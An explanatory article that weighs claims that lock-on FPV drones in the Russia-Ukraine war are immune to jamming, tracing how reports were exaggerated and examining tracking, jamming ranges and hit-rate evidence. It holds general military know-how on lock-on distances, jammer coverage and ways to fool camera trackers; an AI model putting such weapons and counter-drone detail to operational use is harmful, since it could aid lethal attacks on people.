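# Do FPV drones with "auto-capture" lock-on make electronic warfare useless?

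## Where does the claim that lock-on defeats jamming come from?

Some of the small attack drones that Russian and Ukrainian soldiers fly in the war in Ukraine have a lock-on function. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone then steers itself toward it using its camera and a small onboard computer. Russian writers call this автозахват ("auto-capture"), while manufacturers call it "terminal guidance", "machine vision" or "last-mile autonomy". Since early 2024, soldiers, volunteers and manufacturers on both sides have said that lock-on lets a drone continue its attack despite electronic warfare (EW), the military use of radio signals to detect, disrupt or deceive an enemy's equipment. Some have said that EW no longer works against such drones at all.

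FPV ("first-person view") drones are small, cheap attack drones that a pilot steers while wearing goggles that show live video from the drone's camera. Jajcay (2025) describes them in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, drawing on six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team. The usual model has four propellers and measures 7 to 12 inches along each side. The pilot sits up to 10 kilometres away and flies the drone straight into the target, where a charge of up to 1.5 kilograms explodes. A sortie costs about $500 in materiel.

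An FPV pilot sends commands to the drone over one radio channel, the control link, and receives pictures from it over another, the video link. A jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the same channel so that the receiver can no longer use the one it needs, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains. The pilot then loses either control of the drone or sight of where it is going, depending on which frequency is jammed, Reuters reported in March 2024. Armies once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment. By late 2024, jammers had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Enemy electronic warfare brought down drones on 31 percent of the sorties that Jajcay's team flew, and he writes that FPV flights became practically impossible when jammers were on.

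Radio links also fail where nobody is jamming. The signal needs a reasonably clear line between pilot and drone, and hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can block it. The radio horizon is the distance or height beyond which this happens. The Kyiv Independent describes it as the point where the Earth's curvature cuts off the video signal that cheap strike drones depend on. It matters most in the last seconds of an attack, because the drone has to come down close to the ground to hit its target. Jajcay describes pilots who climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia will carry it there once they have lost control. Two Ukrainian journalists, Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, in *Robot war is delayed*, give both jamming and the radio horizon as reasons why developers took up machine vision. So a video in which the picture breaks up just before a hit does not on its own prove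 that the drone beat a jammer.

Fibre-optic FPV drones avoid both problems by carrying commands and video over a thin cable that unwinds behind them in flight, which leaves no radio link to jam. Ukrainska Pravda's *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (2025) traces the idea to wire-guided anti-tank missiles such as the Soviet Fagot of the 1970s, and dates the first Russian and Ukrainian prototypes to 2023. Robert Tollast of RUSI, a London defence institute, notes that these drones also keep their signal behind obstacles. However, the cable can snag, and Jajcay found that 10 kilometres of it roughly doubled the price of the drone. "Immune to jamming" is accurate for fibre-optic drones, but it means something different for drones with lock-on, which usually still fly most of the way by radio.

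The claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that jamming close to the target no longer reliably stops these drones, because the pilot has already locked on by the time the drone reaches the jammer. The strong version is that electronic warfare as a whole no longer works against them, even during the flight before lock-on, when the drone still needs its pilot. A Ukrainian operator who uses lock-on told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that under jamming "you won't even be able to fly to the target". The operator valued the function mainly for getting past terrain and the radio horizon.

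### An intercepted picture and a fundraising video

Russian forces had lock-on in a larger weapon before they had it in FPV drones. They introduced machine vision in mid to late 2023 on the Lancet-3, a fixed-wing drone that circles over an area before diving at a target, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington. But footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle and then veering off into a pile of debris.

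Later accounts of FPV lock-on usually go back to a Telegram post of 6 January 2024 by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist with the call sign "Flash". He wrote that Russian forces were using a drone with machine vision and automatic target acquisition, whose video link he had intercepted. FPV drones of the time sent unencrypted analogue video, so anyone close enough who knew the frequency could watch it, as *How Is the Drone War Evolving, and Why Is Ukraine Lagging Behind in It?* (Yan, 2024) explained a few weeks later. Intercepted video is good evidence that the function existed, but much weaker evidence of how the drone would behave under jamming.

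ISW relayed the post a day later in two sentences of its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 7, 2024* (2024), without adding its own judgment. It wrote that a Ukrainian military analyst, whom it did not name in the text, had stated that the drone was more accurate, less reliant on a human pilot and "not affected by" EW. The endnotes cite Beskrestnov's Telegram channel and a Russian one, RVvoenkor.

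In March 2024 Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* repeated the item, calling the drones "immune" to electronic warfare, "according to ISW". In April Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* also cited ISW but called the drones "resistant". "Immune" is a fair paraphrase of "not affected", while "resistant" is a weaker claim, since a resistant drone may still fail some of the time. The new attribution probably added more to the claim's credibility than the new wording did, because readers now saw one specialist's Telegram post presented as a research institute's finding.

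Beskrestnov's own fuller account was narrower than any of these. In February 2024 he described on television what he called the first recorded case, and OBOZ.UA's *Russian army starts using "smart" drones with machine vision in Ukraine* (2024) summarised it. Russian troops in the Kherson sector had sent a drone at a Ukrainian marines' boat, and EW blocked it. They then launched a test model with machine vision, which hit. He said that losing the picture does not affect such a drone, and that the pilot only has to take off, bring it to the target and fix the target on the screen. This is the weak version of the claim, since a pilot still has to bring the drone to the target. It is also the closest the early reports come to comparing drones with and without lock-on, though it rests on one flight of each. The dates do not quite fit, because he put the attack about three weeks before the broadcast,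 which is after his post of 6 January.

Beskrestnov was warning his own side about an enemy weapon. Mariia Berlinska, who directs Ukraine's Aerial Reconnaissance Support Centre, also warned in January that Russian engineers were close to a breakthrough in automatic tracking, Kyiv Post reported. Such warnings also serve to get Ukraine to build the same technology faster, and alarming language is more effective for that purpose than careful language.

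The Ukrainian counterpart appeared in late March 2024, when Serhii Sternenko, an activist who raises money for FPV drones, posted a video of a drone that locks onto a Russian tank, loses contact with its pilot a few seconds later and still hits the tank. He credited the 60th and 63rd Mechanised Brigades and said the drone had flown through active jamming. Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine VISION* (2024) reprints the full post, which is more cautious than most interpretations of it. Sternenko wrote that the drones "cancel out the effects of the enemy's EW in most cases" and that the technology "needs improvement and scaling-up". He then asked his followers for 50 million hryvnias (about $1.28 million) as a birthday present, to buy more than 1,300 such drones and pay for further development.

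Sternenko asserted the weak version of the claim, and he hedged it. He also had an obvious reason to make the video look good. The hedge is some evidence of his honesty, but a fundraiser would also want to present a technology as promising and still in need of work. None of this shows that the drone missed the tank or that nobody was jamming it.

Some retellings kept his caution. Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge in Ukraine* repeated that the technology needed improvement, and used the word "invulnerable" only for a Russian fibre-optic drone that Ukraine had recently obtained. The Ukrainska Pravda article that included Sternenko's post conceded that machine vision would struggle in bad weather and would be unlikely to find a tank's weak point, but it dropped his qualifier "in most cases" and predicted that machine vision "will effectively cancel out EW effects".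 The article was sponsored by the company Octava Defence, and a good part of it promotes machine-vision surveillance cameras.

*Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s FPV Drones*, by Thomas Newdick of the American defence site The War Zone, called the claims "a bit overblown". By then Sternenko had posted a second video, of a drone from the 46th Airmobile Brigade attacking a car parked by a road. Newdick pointed out that both targets were stationary. A drone whose autopilot merely holds its last course when the link breaks could also hit a stationary target, and nothing in the footage rules this out. Kyiv Post similarly cautioned that nobody outside the project knew how the drones did it. Newdick in effect accepted the weak version of the claim. He expected the function to help against very local jamming, such as from a jammer mounted on the target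 vehicle, and just as much when a drone loses line of sight near the ground, below the radio horizon.

A captured drone soon gave a reason to doubt the strong version. In early April 2024 the commander of the Ukrainian drone unit Magyar's Birds, call sign "Magyar", published an analysis of a Russian FPV drone with lock-on. Euromaidan Press reported that the Russians had lost it to Ukrainian EW in Kherson Oblast, in the same April article that called such drones "resistant". Nobody reported whether the pilot had locked on before the link failed, so the loss does not count against the weak version. Magyar was impressed with the lock-on module. He thought that, for a modest extra cost, it dealt with the main cause of failed attacks, which he identified as losing the link to jamming or the radio horizon.

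### Russian reports of "invulnerable" drones

In Russia, the strong version of the claim came from a manufacturer. In June 2024 the news site www1.ru published *Неуязвимые к РЭБ* (2024), "Invulnerable to EW", in which Alexander Gryaznov of the Novosibirsk firm KB Mikrob said of its FPV drone that "it cannot be jammed" and that EW equipment "will no longer work". His explanation supports a weaker claim, because it covers only the end of the flight, when the software keeps the object in view, takes over control and completes the attack without the operator. Gryaznov also said that tests indicated 90 percent accuracy, without describing the tests, and that the army would receive about 3,000 of the kits that year. His company stood to gain from army orders. In March 2025, when he announced a large increase in production, www1.ru (2025) described the drone as "protected" from EW.

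The strongest claim came from the same site, www1.ru, in January 2025. It reported that a new batch of attack drones with computer-aided targeting was "completely invulnerable" to EW systems, but added in the next sentence that their exact characteristics were "not yet known". The only support it gave was that the self-guidance system had already flown on the Lancet, the weapon that had swerved into the debris a year earlier.

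About two weeks later, www1.ru's *Innovative kamikaze drones with automatic target acquisition developed for the Russian military*, which credits the state broadcaster RT, quoted a serviceman with the call sign "Tsypa". He said that the operator aims and captures the target, and the drone does the rest; even if an EW station "tries to resist", the target still gets hit. His unit had flown more than 100 sorties, mostly at night, but he gave no count of hits or of drones that failed to get within range of a target. He describes an attack after lock-on, which is again the weak version of the claim, whereas the line under the headline describes EW stations as "unable to interfere" with the drones at all.

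The announcement reported worldwide in September 2025 follows the same pattern. It came from a 28 August report by the Russian state news agency TASS, *Moscow-based specialists develop AI technology making UAVs invulnerable to e-warfare*. TASS described the drones, a model called Boomerang, as "invulnerable" in the headline and "completely resistant" in the text. Both descriptions came from an unnamed defence-industry source who, when quoted directly, claimed only that the drone can pursue a target "once identified by the operator", even if it is jammed or loses video. The source also said the system had been instrumental in taking the town of Chasov Yar, but gave no figures.

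Each retelling changed something. On the same day, www1.ru (2025) called the drones "completely invulnerable". It also said that the drone chooses the exact aim point, such as one track of a tank or one window of a building, whereas TASS had reported that operators can refine it during the approach. On 2 September the trade site Defense Mirror used "resistant" in the headline of *Russia Develops AI Target-Locking Drone Tech Resistant to Electronic Warfare* (2025) and "immune" in the text, whereas TASS had put the stronger claim in its headline. Defence Connect titled its article *Russia boasts of automatic track and lock drone outside human control*, although a person selects the drone's target. The strong claim was also made about Ukrainian drones. That December, the American commentator David Axe's headline *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them* (2025) went on to say that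 AI drones "Fly Right Thru Both".

TASS and RT belong to the Russian state, which is at war, and reports of a weapon that the enemy cannot stop could encourage Russian readers and demoralize Ukrainian soldiers who rely on jammers. That motive does not make the reports false, just as Sternenko's appeal for money did not make his video false. But over two years, the people on both sides who described particular attacks mostly claimed that the drone kept going after lock-on. The broader claim that EW had stopped working came from a salesman, sponsored copy and headlines.

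By May 2026 TASS had a different explanation for the same drone's success against EW. TASS's *Boomerang UAV immune to electronic warfare, can fly over 45 km* quotes a Russian lieutenant, call sign "Belka", who credits new frequency bands that Ukrainian systems could not yet detect. Further down, the article mentions lock-on, citing an earlier comment by an industry source. Beskrestnov has also published photographs of an updated Boomerang. According to prm.ua's *Russia has modernized the Boomerang FPV drone*, he found a target guidance system, better reception and the ability to change frequency quickly. The drone's makers were still improving its radio link, which suggests that jamming still mattered.

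## How does lock-on work, and which jamming does it get past?

In a lock-on attack, a pilot steers the FPV drone by radio until the last part of the flight, which is automatic. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a practice run outside Kyiv with a drone from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes lock-on modules. The pilot flew the drone with a control stick, selected a moving car as the target, and let go of the stick after a red flash on the monitor showed that the module had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car while its onboard computer kept correcting the course. According to NPR, the computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

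This supports the basic claim that the drone can follow a moving car with nobody steering. But the company was showing its own product at its own test site, and NPR describes no jamming during the flight.

Footage from the war shows a rougher version of the same sequence. In May 2025 the Telegram channel NIP Tysk published video from a Ukrainian FPV drone that Russian forces had reportedly intercepted. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* gives a timeline of the video, based on an analysis by Defense Express. The warning "RXLOSS" appears several times early on, which means the drone has stopped receiving its pilot's commands. At 56 seconds a menu shows the module is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later the drone locks on, the text on the screen changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone steers itself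 from there.

Those signal losses came before lock-on, when the pilot still needed the link and evidently got it back each time. So the footage mainly shows a pilot working through a patchy link and then handing control to the module. It is weaker evidence for the headline's claim of "bypasses Russian jamming", especially since terrain can also interrupt the signal. Neither Euromaidan Press nor Espreso's *Ukrainian FPV drones with targeting systems offer new edge* (2025), which covered the same footage, reports what the drone hit. Still, a Russian channel had little reason to advertise a Ukrainian module, so the video is better evidence of how an attack unfolds than a manufacturer's clip would be.

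Both articles add that losing the link before lock-on can end the mission. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a similar handover in its longer-range "middle strike" drones, where AI takes over only as the drone approaches the target.

### What the module follows

Once the pilot has marked a target, the module has to find it again in every new camera image. VGI-9, a Ukrainian company that writes lock-on software, described the process to Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko. The software cleans up the image and picks out contours. A neural network (software trained on examples) then recognises the object and its motion, and the module uses the result to steer the drone. It also has to allow for gusts, the weight of the drone's load and the target's speed.

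*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of camera drones that follow people, describes the tracking step in detail. The software stores an image of the target when the user selects it. For each new frame, it proposes several boxes where the target might be, each with a position, width, height and confidence score, and keeps the box with the highest score. The drone then turns or changes height to bring that box back to the centre of the frame. A drone that films people also moves forward or back to keep the box the same size, whereas an attack drone keeps closing in, so the box grows until the drone hits the target.

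This method can fail even without interference. Some box always has the highest score, even when the vehicle is hidden behind a tree, so the drone may fly toward a bush unless the software rejects low scores.

How easily that happens depends on what the software has learned. A simple tracker looks for the same pattern of light and dark pixels and does not need to recognise it as a truck. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking that ordinary digital cameras have had for years. Shadows change the pattern, tree cover hides part of it, and a turning vehicle shows a side that was not in the stored picture. The target also grows on the screen as the drone approaches. At 20 metres per second, a drone flies from 100 to 50 metres away in 2.5 seconds, which doubles the target's size on the screen, and the next doubling takes half as long. A tracker can cope with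 these changes by updating its stored picture, but it may then store a mistake and follow it.

Other modules learn from many images to recognise a type of object. The Fourth Law's staff told NPR that they trained its network on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that such a module can hold a target through shadows and treelines where a lock on a set of pixels would fail. He sells the module, but his explanation is plausible because a half-shaded truck still has the shape of a truck. Recognition can also help before lock-on. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* describes a test in which the software outlined people in green, then turned the outline of the person under the crosshair red when tracking began.

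Recognition also has limits. Video arrives at 30 or more frames per second, and analysing all of it takes a lot of computing power, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* by the Washington think tank CSIS. An FPV drone can carry only a small computer. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's training footage comes from cheap analogue cameras and can teach software to tell a tank from a person, but not much more. Ihor Raikov, a Ukrainian platoon commander, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that Russian troops now hide so well that only a human can spot them.

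The evidence on weather is mixed. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that hamper target recognition. In a trial that the Kyiv Independent watched, light rain blurred the camera of a drone that was using reconnaissance photographs to find its target, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself. But Axe reports that AI drones of Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps picked out vehicles in poor visibility, whereas an ordinary pilot in fog may have to come within about 50 feet of a vehicle to make out its shape. These reports are compatible, because software may detect a faint outline that a pilot would miss on a small screen but cannot detect anything through thick enough fog or a lens covered in water.

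### How far away a drone can lock on

A pilot may see a target long before the module can lock onto it, because a distant target covers only a few pixels. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera has a 120-degree field of view and a picture 720 pixels wide. A vehicle 7 metres long, seen from the side at 500 metres, takes up about 0.8 degrees. If the lens spreads the view evenly, each degree gets 6 pixels and the vehicle is about 5 pixels long. If the lens keeps straight lines straight, it squeezes the middle of the picture, and the vehicle there is only about 3 pixels long. At 100 metres, the vehicle is about 15 to 24 pixels long, depending on the lens.

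A pilot may know that a speck of 3 to 5 pixels is a truck because it is moving along a road or because the crew of a reconnaissance drone has reported a truck there, but the module can use only the pixels. This fits what a drone manufacturer told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko: FPV cameras were not good enough to recognise targets at 500 metres, and crews often struggled to get a quadcopter close enough to lock on.

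Manufacturers give a wide range of lock-on distances. *Russia Develops AI Target-Locking Drone Tech Resistant to Electronic Warfare* quotes an industry source as saying early Russian versions could lock on within 200 metres. The Russian company Kaysant gives 500 metres for one of its drones, according to EurAsian Times. The Ukrainian company ZIR System told CSIS that its module locks on from 1 kilometre. ZIR supplies its own digital camera, and a sharper picture or a narrower field of view would put more pixels on the target. All these figures come from people with an interest in claiming long distances, and none comes with a description of the target, the light or the success rate.

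The longest distance comes from a Ukrainian pilot, call sign "Mex", who said in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) that he can set a mark when he is 2 to 3 kilometres from a car and the system will adjust to it. In the illustration above, a vehicle at that distance would cover about one pixel or less. His drone may have a much better camera, or it may fly toward the marked spot and pick up the car once it is large enough to recognise, since he also said that the system has a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and other objects. Either way, the pilot's part of the flight would end much earlier, which matters a great deal for jamming.

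### Jamming before and after lock-on

A jammer has no fixed range, because its effect depends on whether its interference is stronger than the wanted signal at the receiver, as Maksym Teftul of TAF Industries, a Ukrainian manufacturer of drones and jammers, explained in RBC-Ukraine's *Artificial intelligence and "autopilot"* (2026). A jammer reaches further against a drone far from its pilot, because the pilot's commands arrive weaker.

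A jammer on a tank might cut the control link within 150 metres. If the module locks on at 400 metres, the drone has already flown 250 metres on its own when it reaches the jamming, so losing the link makes no difference. Andrii Atamanenko, who is responsible for FPV drones at TAF, made the same point to RBC-Ukraine about jammers beside a target. Lock-on also helps when nobody is jamming, for instance when the drone drops below the radio horizon. 24 Kanal's *Even though the Russians are jamming communications* (2026) describes a larger strike drone, Hornet, that can lose its Starlink satellite connection in a steep dive and then finish the attack by itself.

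Jammers that broadcast in all directions typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to Ukrainska Pravda. A drone that locks on 200 metres from its target would often still need its pilot's control inside that radius, while one that locks on at 500 metres would not. If the Russian figures are right, the increase in lock-on range from early modules to newer ones was enough to get past a typical trench or vehicle jammer.

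Now suppose that a stronger jammer near the same tank cuts control or video at 1,500 metres. The pilot has to mark the target at 400 metres but loses the drone before then, so the module never gets a target to follow. Directional antennas can jam drones several kilometres away, although their operators need to know where the drone is coming from. Kvertus, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says its Mirage system has a range of up to 20 kilometres with a directional antenna and 8 kilometres in all directions. The company estimates that covering the whole front would take 6,000 of them, and in August 2025 it had raised only a tenth of the money. Long-range jamming can therefore prevent lock-on, but in many places a pilot may not encounter it.

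Jamming the video link also prevents lock-on, because pilots cannot mark a target they cannot see. Radio specialist Beskrestnov has said that Russian troops are trying to concentrate their jamming on the video channels of Ukrainian FPV drones, according to 112.ua's *Russian EW blinding Ukrainian FPV drones*. Jamming satellite navigation has much less effect at this stage because both the pilot and the module steer by the camera.

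Drone makers have responded by trying to protect the flight before lock-on. Some drones switch between two widely separated frequency bands. Some lock-on modules also have a "cruise control", which RBC-Ukraine describes as an autopilot that holds course and height if the link fails while the pilot is searching for a target, until the link returns. This can carry a drone through a belt of jamming, including jamming by its own side, which brings down many drones. It helps much less if the jammer is next to the target, because the drone will arrive overhead with its link to the pilot still down.

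A drone that could navigate and find a target by itself would avoid this problem. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that, according to Russian experts, the Tyuvik drone's autopilot uses stored maps and image recognition and needs neither satellite navigation nor a link to the pilot. In LB.ua's *It is already impossible to stop development* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade say their Bumblebee drones can pick out and lock onto a target with or without a pilot, even under jamming. These functions go beyond the lock-on that most FPV crews use, and they raise the legal question of who selects the target.

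For a drone that does need its pilot, the chance of a hit is the product of three probabilities:

P(hit) = P(reach lock point) × P(lock) × P(hold track)

Suppose that the only jammer is a weak one beside the target, and that the drone has a 0.9 chance of reaching the lock point, the place from which the module can lock on. If the drone gets there, the module has a 0.8 chance of locking on, and if it locks on, it has a 0.8 chance of keeping the target until the drone hits. With these invented values, the overall chance of a hit is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. If long-range jamming lowers the chance of reaching the lock point to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the chance of a hit falls to 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.19. Even a perfect module, which always locked on and never lost the target, would raise that only to 0.3.

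If a pilot who gets the same drone to the same point without lock-on has a 0.3 chance of keeping the link and hitting, the overall hit rate is 0.27 with the weak jammer and 0.09 with the long-range one. With these numbers, lock-on roughly doubles the hit rate against either jammer, and long-range jamming cuts it by two thirds compared with the weak jammer, with or without lock-on. So a drone pilot who reports that lock-on made a big difference against jamming and an opposing EW operator who reports that jamming still stopped most of the drones could both be telling the truth.

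In practice the three probabilities affect one another. A noisy picture makes the target harder to mark, which lowers P(lock). A module that locks on from further away raises P(reach lock point), because the drone needs its radio for less of the flight.

### Defences that do not use radio

After lock-on, the drone depends on its camera and onboard computer, which jamming of the radio links doesn't affect. Smoke can still hide the target from the camera, nets can stop the drone, and soldiers or other drones can bring down such a small, fragile aircraft. Euromaidan Press' *Russia deploys FPV drone ambushes on roads. Ukraine hunts and destroys them* (2025) links to a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle on recycled fishing nets as a frontline defence against drones. Fibre-optic drones are vulnerable in the same way. Euromaidan Press reported that a pilot from Ukraine's 68th Jaeger Brigade destroyed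 one in flight with an ordinary FPV drone.

Decoys work by deceiving the pilot or software that chooses the target. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which according to CSIS confuse human operators as well as recognition software. If the pilot marks a decoy, a good lock-on module makes the drone more likely to hit it.

Experiments suggest that the tracking itself can also be deceived. Xie and colleagues tested three commercial drones that follow people, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, and got them to misjudge their distance and come close enough for the researchers to capture them or make them crash. The study concentrated on tracking within about 20 metres, and none of the drones carried an attack module. Luring an attack drone closer also wouldn't help the person it was targeting. But the study shows that someone can mislead a camera tracker without interfering with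 its radio or software, and that result may carry over to attack drones. It is uncertain whether this would work in practice, partly because a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover those last 20 metres in one second.

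## How well have lock-on drones done in combat?

Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using his products had raised its hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. The article appeared after August 2025, probably that autumn, and calls the results preliminary. It does not name the brigade, give the number of drones the brigade flew or define a hit. Azhnyuk also has a financial interest in the claim because he sells the modules.

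In a study published in the first half of 2025, CSIS gives similar figures, estimating that automatic guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. CSIS had no sponsor for the study and nothing to sell, but it based the estimate on interviews, not flight records. Several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. Some of those companies make the modules, so they have a reason to give generous estimates, as do soldiers who want more modules.

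CSIS adds that a unit now often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence. A unit with a hit rate of p needs an average of 1/p drones per hit. A rate of 70 to 80 percent therefore means about 1.3 to 1.4 drones per hit, and eight or nine drones per hit means a rate of 11 to 13 percent.

How much lock-on helps also depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. If a lock-on module raised every pilot's rate to 75 percent, a novice who started at 10 percent would hit 7.5 times as often, and a pilot who started at 50 percent would hit 1.5 times as often. A large gain for beginners is plausible because the module takes over the hardest part of the flying.

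The 80 percent figure predates both reports. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent in most FPV units, and to as low as 10 percent for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI could raise the rate to around 80 percent, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story from November 2024. Later results may have confirmed the prediction, but interviewees who agree that 80 percent sounds right may also be repeating a number they had already heard.

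The same story reports that NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian software company, had sold more than 15,000 units of its lock-on software to drone manufacturers and delivered more than 10,000 of them. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, said that "three tanks were definitely destroyed", along with many logistics targets. He said heavy jamming around valuable targets often made it impossible to confirm a strike on video.

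Three tanks from 10,000 units can't be read as a hit rate, because many copies of the software may not have flown yet and most FPV drones attack other targets. NORDA had delivered those copies to factories, not to combat units. Still, the company could vouch for only three tanks, though it had every reason to advertise its successes. Sales figures show that manufacturers wanted the software, but they are very weak evidence of how often it worked.

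Lock-on was also still rare in 2024. CSIS reports that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, equal to about 0.5 percent of production.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 is a better-known success for automatic guidance. Ukrainian forces hid drones in lorries and launched them at Russian air bases. 24 Kanal, citing a Business Insider article, reported that the drones lost their signal, continued along a programmed route and hit their assigned targets automatically. But parked aircraft at a known base are much easier to find than a truck under trees. A programmed route also replaces some of the steering that an FPV pilot at the front has to do by radio.

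### What soldiers and manufacturers found at the front

Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, who investigated lock-on for the Ukrainian defence journalism project Oboronka in 2025, found that the drones performed excellently on the training ground but had mixed results in combat. A manufacturer that had been testing machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said that almost everyone was getting mediocre results from it. Besides the weak cameras and the difficulty of getting close enough to lock on, the manufacturer complained that the modules worked poorly against moving targets.

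Companies that sell the software claim better performance. According to CSIS, VGI-9's system can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour, and ZIR gives a limit of 64 kilometres per hour for its own. Both these claims and the complaint could be true, because a car on an open test range stays in view and moves predictably, whereas a driver at the front who has noticed a drone will swerve, brake or head for the trees.

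The anonymous operator who spoke to Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko chose to fly with lock-on, although he said jamming can stop a drone before it gets near the target. He said the drone does not always hit the target exactly, but the chances of a hit would be "much lower" without lock-on. He is one of the more believable witnesses because he had no product to sell and criticised the function as well as praising it. His account suggests that lock-on is a useful improvement, but he gave no figures.

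Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, said that lock-on was already working at the front and that the state was buying it, but listed three drawbacks: the cameras are poor, new modules are difficult to fit to finished drones, and the operator cannot aim at a particular spot, such as a weak point on a tank. Brave1 exists to promote Ukrainian defence technology, so its criticism is more credible than its praise.

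CSIS reports that pilots using VGI-9's module can still make small corrections to their aim after lock-on, as long as they have a link. Jamming prevents these corrections, so Brave1's complaint about aiming still applies when it matters most, and the drone may hit the tank without destroying it. CSIS says operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", so a successful strike in its figures may mean only that the drone hit some part of the target.

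VGI-9's developers blamed their competitors for lock-on's poor reputation. They told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that more than 40 Ukrainian teams were developing guidance systems, and that many had rushed unfinished products to the military, which then concluded that lock-on did not work. The developers sell a rival product, so this explanation suits them, but it is probably partly right. Units use so many different modules that one unit's experience, whether bad or as good as that of Azhnyuk's brigade, is weak evidence about another unit's equipment.

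Installation and training matter too. Oleksandr Soloshchenko, chief engineer of the drone manufacturer General Cherry, said engineers must readapt the software whenever a factory changes components, and pilots need extra training to use it. CSIS reports that this training takes less than a day on average, so component changes are probably the bigger obstacle.

ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. It based this partly on the footage of the Lancet-3 that switched from an armoured vehicle to a pile of debris. ISW also noted that in other footage Lancets hit some artillery and rocket launchers but never went after camouflaged targets. The debris footage is a single case and, like Sternenko's tank video, can't establish how often lock-on works. It does show that a drone can lock on as its makers intended and still miss a large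 vehicle.

ISW's assessment is not fully independent of the Oboronka investigation, because the manufacturer it quotes on "raw" technology, moving targets and weak cameras is evidently the one Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko interviewed. ISW also cites the head of another Ukrainian drone company, who said in summer 2024 that the guidance algorithms were weak and that Russian forces had placed jammers along the front line, not just near targets, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch.

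### Why the hit rates are hard to trust

Jamming hides the results of the attacks in which lock-on matters most. If the video cuts out after the pilot locks on, the pilot can't see whether the drone hit the target, missed or flew into a tree. A reconnaissance drone overhead can sometimes film what happened.

The hit rate depends on which drones the unit counts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 40 before lock-on to jamming, faults and bad weather. The other 60 lock on, and the crew sees 30 hit and 10 miss but never learns what happened to the remaining 20. The confirmed hit rate is 30 percent of all launches, 50 percent of the drones that locked on, or 75 percent of the 40 whose result the crew saw. A manufacturer might honestly quote 75 percent because its module had no influence on the first 40 losses, while a commander who has to replace all 100 drones would care more about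 the 30 percent.

Neither Azhnyuk's claim nor the CSIS estimate comes with an explanation of which flights it covers. If a unit counted every launch before it had lock-on, but afterwards counted only the drones that locked on to a target, its reported hit rate could rise sharply even if its drones hit no more often than before.

The choice of missions can also distort a comparison. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, told Reuters in 2024 that the armed forces were using AI systems in a targeted way in special operations. Crews on such missions may have been better than average, and their targets harder, so their results could make lock-on look better or worse than it is. None of these reports describes a fair test, in which the same pilots would attack similar targets, lock-on would be switched on for randomly chosen drones, and every launch would be counted.

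Units, fundraisers and manufacturers have much more reason to publish hits than misses. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI drones in Ukraine, since companies need an advantage over their competitors and AI "sounds really cool".

However, lock-on can be worth buying even if its hit rate is well below 80 percent. The Kyiv Independent reports that The Fourth Law's module costs roughly $70, which would add 14 percent to the $500 that Jajcay gives for an ordinary sortie. A unit that hits 20 percent of the time would recover the extra cost if its hit rate rose to 23 percent. An army could therefore have good reason to buy very large numbers of these modules even if it believed they helped only a little.

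### The turn to fibre-optic drones

If fibre-optic cable doubles the price of a drone, as Jajcay found, the drone has to hit about twice as often to be worth the money. Both armies bought fibre-optic drones anyway. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko reported in 2025 that the Ukrainian military, government and manufacturers were investing much more in them than in machine vision. Ihor Raikov, the platoon commander who said that only a human could spot well-hidden Russian troops, told them that his unit was concentrating on fibre-optic and ordinary radio drones because there was the most work for them at the front.

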